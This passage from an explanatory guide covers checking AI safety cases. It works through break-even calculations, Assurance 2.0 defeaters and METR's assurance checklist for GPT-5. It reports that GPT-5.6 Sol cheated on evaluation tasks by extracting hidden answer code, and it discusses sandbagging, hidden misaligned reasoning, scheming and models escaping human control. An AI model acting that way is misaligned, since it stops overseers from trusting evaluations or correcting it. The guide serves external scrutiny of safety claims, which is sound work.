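3. *Check when the company set the rule.* The reader compares the dates of the framework, test plan and results, using archived copies if necessary. Here the company published its limit in March and began testing in April. But the number 40 first appears in the final report, so readers can't tell whether the company planned to run more.
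4. *Solve for the break-even value.* The missing share has to be at most 5%. If two numbers are missing, the reader can calculate one for several plausible values of the other.
5. *Compare that value with the evidence.* The reader should use the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range, which is 7.2%. This is above 5%, so the tests do not support the verdict by themselves.

The reader has found that the published evidence is consistent with a share that would reverse the verdict, and can say how much more evidence would remove the doubt. The true share may well be 2%, so the company could still be right.

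### Turning the finding into a challenge

In safety engineering, a defeater is a stated reason to doubt a step of an argument. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, has detailed rules for recording and resolving defeaters. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for defeaters, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains the rules.

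A reviewer attaches the defeater to the exact claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step it challenges. It can begin as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here", which someone then investigates and makes more specific. Until they resolve it, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, count as "unsupported". An unsupported claim may still be true, because a poor argument can be given for a true claim.

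A developer can resolve a defeater in three ways. The developer can refute it with evidence or argument, and keep the exchange on record for later reviewers. If the defeater is correct, the developer has to change the safety case and perhaps the system. The developer can also accept it as a residual risk and explain in writing why the risk is tolerable. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that the only unrefuted defeaters in a finished case are those accepted as residual risks, and that the developer should eliminate all but negligible residual risks.

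Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who claims that a new light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all sound. A reviewer objects that any of them might soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the objection for the bulb only. The claim that the light works remains unsupported because nobody has answered the objection for the switch and the wiring.

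Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for these challenges, based on a review of 46 papers. They complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives a developer nothing to investigate. This is how a reader might fill in the main fields for the invented case:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | Few enough attackers obtain harmful help to keep added harm below $50 million a year |
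| Description | Forty clean trials do not rule out a share above 5%, the break-even value |
| Rationale | With a share of 7%, all 40 trials would be clean about 5% of the time |
| Underlying assumptions | Independent trials; testers as capable as real attackers |
| Severity | High, because the verdict depends on this claim |
| Source | Outside reader, using the published report |
| Status | Open |
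| Possible mitigation | 19 more clean trials, or stronger safeguards and a new test |

The company could refute this defeater by running 19 more trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the company might be tempted to continue, because one failure in 93 trials also gives an upper bound of 5%. But if the true share is 5%, allowing this extension raises the chance of passing to about 7.5%, from just under 5% if the company stops at 59 trials. It should therefore write down the full plan before it resumes testing. Raising the limit to $75 million would also bring the results within the limit, but readers could see the change.

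Using a form does not guarantee a good challenge. In one of Gohar and colleagues' own examples, a drone has to react to nearby aircraft within two seconds. The card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of this limit. That is correct only if the delays exceeded two seconds or the limit also covers other steps. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor challenges and leaves out the serious ones to make a case look well tested.

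Outside challengers can reduce this problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends them after applying Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case on cyberattacks. It also calculates that 95% confidence in a conclusion that depends on seven independent components requires about 99.3% confidence in each. If a challenge lowered one component to 90%, the overall figure would fall to about 86%. The paper points out that Assurance 2.0 lets developers choose how much confidence or evidence is enough, so a challenger may still need to ask a company that follows the method for its thresholds.

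*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies defeaters to a real AI safety case. It numbers each defeater to match the claim it challenges, notes which ones Google DeepMind had already found, and recommends a fix where possible. Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and awareness of its situation to do severe harm, so a model lacking either would be safe. The reviewers objected that a stealthy model could do harm without much awareness, because someone might supply the relevant information in its instructions. They recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

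A missing threshold can itself be a defeater. In their 2026 safety case for a robot maker's AI coding agent, Barrett and colleagues list "No alternative threshold available" as an open challenge to the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities. They consider it a structural problem for that argument but a smaller one for the whole case, which relies more on controls over what the agent can do. They add that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, not that the case will fail.

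### METR's questions to OpenAI about GPT-5

Some assumptions behind a safety verdict concern facts that only the developer knows. In 2025, as part of a three-week evaluation of GPT-5 before its release, METR asked OpenAI a set of questions about these assumptions, which METR called an "assurance checklist". OpenAI summarises the main assumptions and its answers in the model's system card.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR, in summary |
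|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training computation, and its written reasoning should be as easy to monitor as METR would assume |
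| METR's results agreed with the evidence available to OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would "drastically improve performance" |

Answering such questions commits a developer to statements that others can later show to be false. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

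The answers would be more useful with numbers. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead them about its abilities or copy itself and operate beyond human control. It thought this would probably remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. On the time measure alone, that improvement was a factor of 1.5, and another would take the estimate to nearly 3 hours 25 minutes. An internal tool that improved GPT-5 by 50% on this measure would use up the whole margin, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have called that "drastic". METR's uncertainty range, 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, also extends past that point, though METR used other evidence too.

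The public has not seen the full exchange. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the published evaluation left out details and specific wording from the checklist, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR also noted that its access came late. If it had found a significant risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because before release OpenAI could use the model internally and thieves could try to steal it.

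METR has since extended the approach from single models to whole companies. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) credits the GPT-5 work with inspiring a plan for regular assessments that draw on information requested from developers. After the first assessment, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) said that, for misalignment risks, periodic company assessments were much more promising than checks on one model at release. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to the first assessment's questionnaire.

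In that evaluation, as in Google's RE-Bench tests, the result depended heavily on the scoring rule. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. METR estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time as 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It did not treat any of these figures as reliable, and based its view of the model's abilities on long-term trends and other test scores from OpenAI.

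OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing risk conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What the procedure cannot find

A reader who follows all five steps will still miss a false input that fits the rest of the argument. If 600 people a year would seek help instead of 200, the fictional company's formula would give $60 million, and nothing in the report would reveal the mistake. The checklist has the same weakness, because METR could not independently verify most of OpenAI's answers.

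Unreported tests are just as hard to detect. If the true share is 5%, a single run of 59 trials has just under a 5% chance of being clean. A company that repeats the whole test ten times has about a 39% chance of getting at least one clean run. If it publishes only that run, the arithmetic in its report will still be correct, so to find the others a reader would need a complete log of the tests, or a statement from someone who had seen one.

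The formula may also leave out an important route to harm. The invented company counts only attackers who have to get past its safeguards. If someone stole the model at the start of the year and released it without safeguards, all 200 attackers could obtain harmful help, and the added harm would be $1 billion that year. A 3% chance of this would use up almost all of the $30 million left below the limit. Break-even calculations can't reveal such a gap because they vary only the inputs the company chose to include, so finding it takes someone who knows how models get stolen.

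The procedure also cannot show whether $50 million is the right limit. The company's customers and the people its model might harm could reasonably want a lower limit, but they would have to argue for it on other grounds.
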